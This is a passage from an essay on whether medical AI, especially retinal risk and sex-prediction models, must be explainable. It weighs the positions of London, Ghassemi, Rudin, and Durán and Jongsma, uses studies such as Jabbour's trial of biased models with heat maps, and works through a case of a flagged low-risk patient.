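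Drugs are also more stable than software. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that correctly predicts more severe cancer for patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may keep predicting severe cancer there and lead surgeons to operate unnecessarily.

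A company can keep a model from changing by freezing its weights, but cameras and patients still vary. With the same weights, the Japanese retinal age model had an average error of 2.78 years in Japan and 8.63 years in London. Drugs also work less well in some patients than in those who took part in the trials, so models differ from drugs here in degree. However, replacing a clinic's camera changes the model's input for every patient in a single day, and a drug like aspirin doesn't undergo a comparable change.

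The comparison therefore supports a stricter standard than current retinal products have met. Neither CLAiR nor Dr Noon CVD appears to have been through a randomised trial, and London himself wants prospective trials that compare such systems with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Véliz and colleagues argue that if a flagged patient takes a statin and stays well, nobody can tell whether she needed it, so only a trial with a comparison group can reveal overtreatment.

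A trial would also measure whether doctors act on the score, which accuracy does not capture. Suppose a black box identifies 90 of every 100 high-risk patients, and doctors act on half of its warnings and treat 45 patients. Doctors might act on 70% of the warnings from a model that identifies only 80 but gives reasons, and they would then treat 56. The less accurate model would do more good, provided its reasons don't make doctors equally ready to act on false alarms.

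### Models designed to be understood

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations added to a finished model are unreliable but reaches the opposite conclusion to London and Ghassemi. She wants people to make high-stakes decisions with models whose own calculations they can follow. An added explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the explanations are wrong for 10% of patients, a doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

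Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

The retinal equivalent is the rule that flags every man over 60, which made slightly fewer total errors than CLAiR in UK Biobank but missed more people at risk. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. For CLAiR, that would mean publishing a comparison with predictions based on age and sex, which the American College of Cardiology's account of the trial does not include. This would take very little work, and people who share London's view of explanations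 have as much reason to want it as Rudin does.

Her argument is strongest for data that consist of named facts. For images, she admits that interpretability is hard even to define. She describes networks that find typical parts of the training images, called prototypes, and compare new images with them:

class score = w₁ × (similarity to prototype 1) + w₂ × (similarity to prototype 2) + …

A prototype network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so an explanation that cites them can't misrepresent the calculation. According to Rudin, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

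This would help less with predicting sex from the retina. The network could show a doctor that a patch of the patient's macula resembles a patch from a woman's, but the doctor would see two orange patches without knowing what they have in common. The BagNets that predict sex have the same limitation. A model built from named measurements avoids it, but may be less accurate. The Kumejima model, which uses 42 measurements, had an AUC of only 0.80, compared with 0.93 for Korot's network and 0.97 for Google's. The populations differ, but a gap this large suggests that making a model interpretable does currently reduce its accuracy in this task.

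Rudin could reply that nobody has found the right measurements yet. She argues that if a black box can use a pattern, an interpretable model might find it too, because a dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of such models probably includes a simple one. When quite different kinds of model perform similarly on the same data, she takes that as a sign that many such models exist. That sign is missing so far for predicting sex from retinal images, where deep networks have done much better than regressions on measured features.

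### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's result without knowing how the model reached it. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if the process produces trustworthy results most of the time. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations: checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether the results hold up when the model is varied, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement.

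They also object to explaining one program with another, because the doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against heat maps but a weaker one against Rudin's proposal, because anyone can redo a weighted sum of seven measurements by hand.

Retinal risk scores do only moderately well on the four indicators. CLAiR needed a correction for patients with diabetes. Dr Noon CVD has been used in Korean hospitals, but use alone is not evidence of success. The main difficulty is expert judgement, to which Durán and Jongsma give particular weight in medicine, because no expert can tell from a retinal photograph whether a surprising score is reasonable.

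Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that their account does not require it, but Véliz and colleagues quote another passage that calls it "necessary, although not sufficient". In their *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were among the commentators' most prominent worries.

Their more useful contribution is to separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. Neither greater accuracy nor an explanation of the algorithm would settle the disagreement.

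### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Most supporters of explanations expect them to help doctors follow a model's good advice and reject the bad. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. They read another 90 papers in full but excluded them because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

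Several studies reported that explanations that show similar cases or use medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions of the system and measured outcomes. Explanations that mark parts of an image, such as heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

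An experiment can find a benefit without showing that clinicians became better judges of the advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations increased accuracy, but all of the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely made people more likely to agree would have had the same effect. Suppose clinicians accept 70% of all advice without an explanation and 85% with one, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy would rise if all the advice were right and fall if it were all wrong.

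Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included deliberately bad advice in their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

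The participants judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

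| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, far more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of that loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. A moderate benefit remains possible, since the interval includes recoveries of more than half the loss, but clinicians would still be less accurate than with no advice.

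These figures can be used to estimate how much bad advice a hospital could tolerate. If a share p of its cases received biased advice and the rest received standard advice, the average change in accuracy without heat maps would be

2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

percentage points. This is negative once p exceeds about 20%. With heat maps, the changes are 4.4 and −9.1, and the limit rises to about 33%. Both limits are rough because the intervals are wide, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

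The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A map that highlights bones should make a doctor doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, and evidently many did not. The participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed more.

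A retinal heat map would be even harder to use for checking a model than a heat map of a chest scan. Doctors can tell that a pneumonia map is wrong if it highlights the bones, because pneumonia is in the lungs. They couldn't spot a similar error in a map for sex or retinal age, because no one knows where in the retina the evidence for those should be.

These results favour London and Ghassemi on heat maps. They don't count against Rudin, who also rejects such explanations, and Jabbour's experiment did not test a model that was interpretable by design. The results also weaken the idea that keeping a doctor in charge is enough protection against a faulty model. Véliz and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate the reliability of computer advice.

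### A flagged patient with a low risk score

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4% by the standard formula, but retinal software flags her as high risk. Her doctor has to decide whether to offer a statin, which American doctors commonly consider once ten-year risk reaches 7.5%.

The doctor should first find out what the software was trained to predict. CLAiR estimates the formula's result, so if the formula has already given 4%, the flag is a wrong estimate of a number she has. The only exception is if the formula's inputs were wrong, so it is worth remeasuring the patient's blood pressure and checking her cholesterol result.

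A model trained on heart attacks or on CT scans could add information. How much it adds depends on the likelihood ratio, the share flagged among people who will have an event divided by the share flagged among people who won't. Here both groups should consist of people with the same formula risk as the patient:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Her odds before the flag are 0.04/0.96, or 0.042. A risk of 7.5% corresponds to odds of 0.081, so the flag would need a likelihood ratio of almost 2 to raise her risk that far. The published results give little reason to expect a ratio that high. In Google's data, adding the photograph to a risk score left the AUC at 0.72. In Trofimova's data, the strongest link between retinal age and any of the diseases was a hazard ratio of 1.20 per standard deviation. Even someone two standard deviations above average would have 1.2²,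 or 1.44, times the usual rate, which would raise a 4% risk to about 5.8%.

The doctor can also check whether the photograph is sharp, take another one, and confirm that staff entered the right age and sex. If the software displays its estimate of blood pressure, she can compare it with a cuff reading. An estimate of 150 in a patient whose cuff shows 118 would probably explain the flag and give her a reason to ignore it. She can ask about risks the formula leaves out, such as heart disease in the family. If she is still unsure, a CT scan for calcium in the heart's arteries would provide separate evidence.

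The doctor can tell the patient that the two results disagree, that the usual score is low, and how often the software was wrong in similar patients, if anyone has measured that. She can't say what in the photograph raised the score. If she pointed to the vessels on a heat map, she would be presenting a guess as a reason. Durán and Jongsma think doctors need to explain what the options mean for the patient, more than how the algorithm works. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A flag alone also hides a value judgement, because someone chose the 7.5% threshold, and a patient who dislikes taking daily tablets might choose a higher one.

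None of the four positions supports prescribing a statin on the flag alone. London would have the doctor ask whether anyone had tested the software for this decision, in people whose risk, calculated by formula, is already known to be low. Ghassemi would have her look for external validation in similar patients and ignore the heat map. Rudin would object that the doctor can't combine the flag with what she already knows, and might, for instance, count the patient's age twice. Durán and Jongsma would add that even when a warning is reliable, the doctor still has to discuss the choice of treatment with the patient.

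They would disagree if a large trial showed that treating such patients reduced heart attacks, but nobody had discovered what the software responds to. London would have the evidence he asks for, and Ghassemi and colleagues probably would too. Rudin would still want to know whether an interpretable model could select the same patients. That would be a reasonable question for the people who build and buy such software, but a poor reason for this doctor to withhold a treatment that works.

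### Explanations for doctors, engineers and biologists

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that explanations have a single purpose. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers typically want to understand a model's inner workings, for instance to find faults, while clinicians care more about whether its output is clinically relevant. Biologists want to learn something about the eye, whether or not anyone uses the model.

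A doctor with one patient needs an explanation that is correct for that patient, and she has a few minutes to judge it. The experiments give little support for using heat maps this way. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts are more promising, but doctors have to know the concepts, and no such concept exists yet for predicting sex from the retina.

Engineers can work with much less reliable explanations because they can examine thousands of predictions and test their suspicions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Such visits predict death, but the model could misjudge patients if the habits of priests or families changed. An engineer who notices this can remove the variable and retrain the model. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends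 comparing what contributes most to correct predictions with what contributes most to incorrect ones. Even Rudin, writing about a pneumonia network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, says that an added explanation would have exposed the problem.

Engineers still have to recognise a fault when an explanation reveals it. A priest's visit or a printed word is obviously not a symptom, but a slight change of colour beside the optic disc could come from the choroid or from the camera's flash. An explanation that correctly identified the colour would leave the engineers unsure whether to remove it, so testing the model on several cameras would be more useful than a better explanation.

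In biology, the purpose of the work is to find an explanation. London's argument does not apply here, because a more accurate prediction of sex helps nobody whose sex is already in the records. Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and biologists need the second. They can even start from a misleading heat map, provided they then measure the suspected difference in new photographs. The Vancouver team formed 14 hypotheses from heat maps and altered images, and only five passed both rounds of testing. That is a respectable result for research, since the team lost little more on the other nine than the time spent measuring them.
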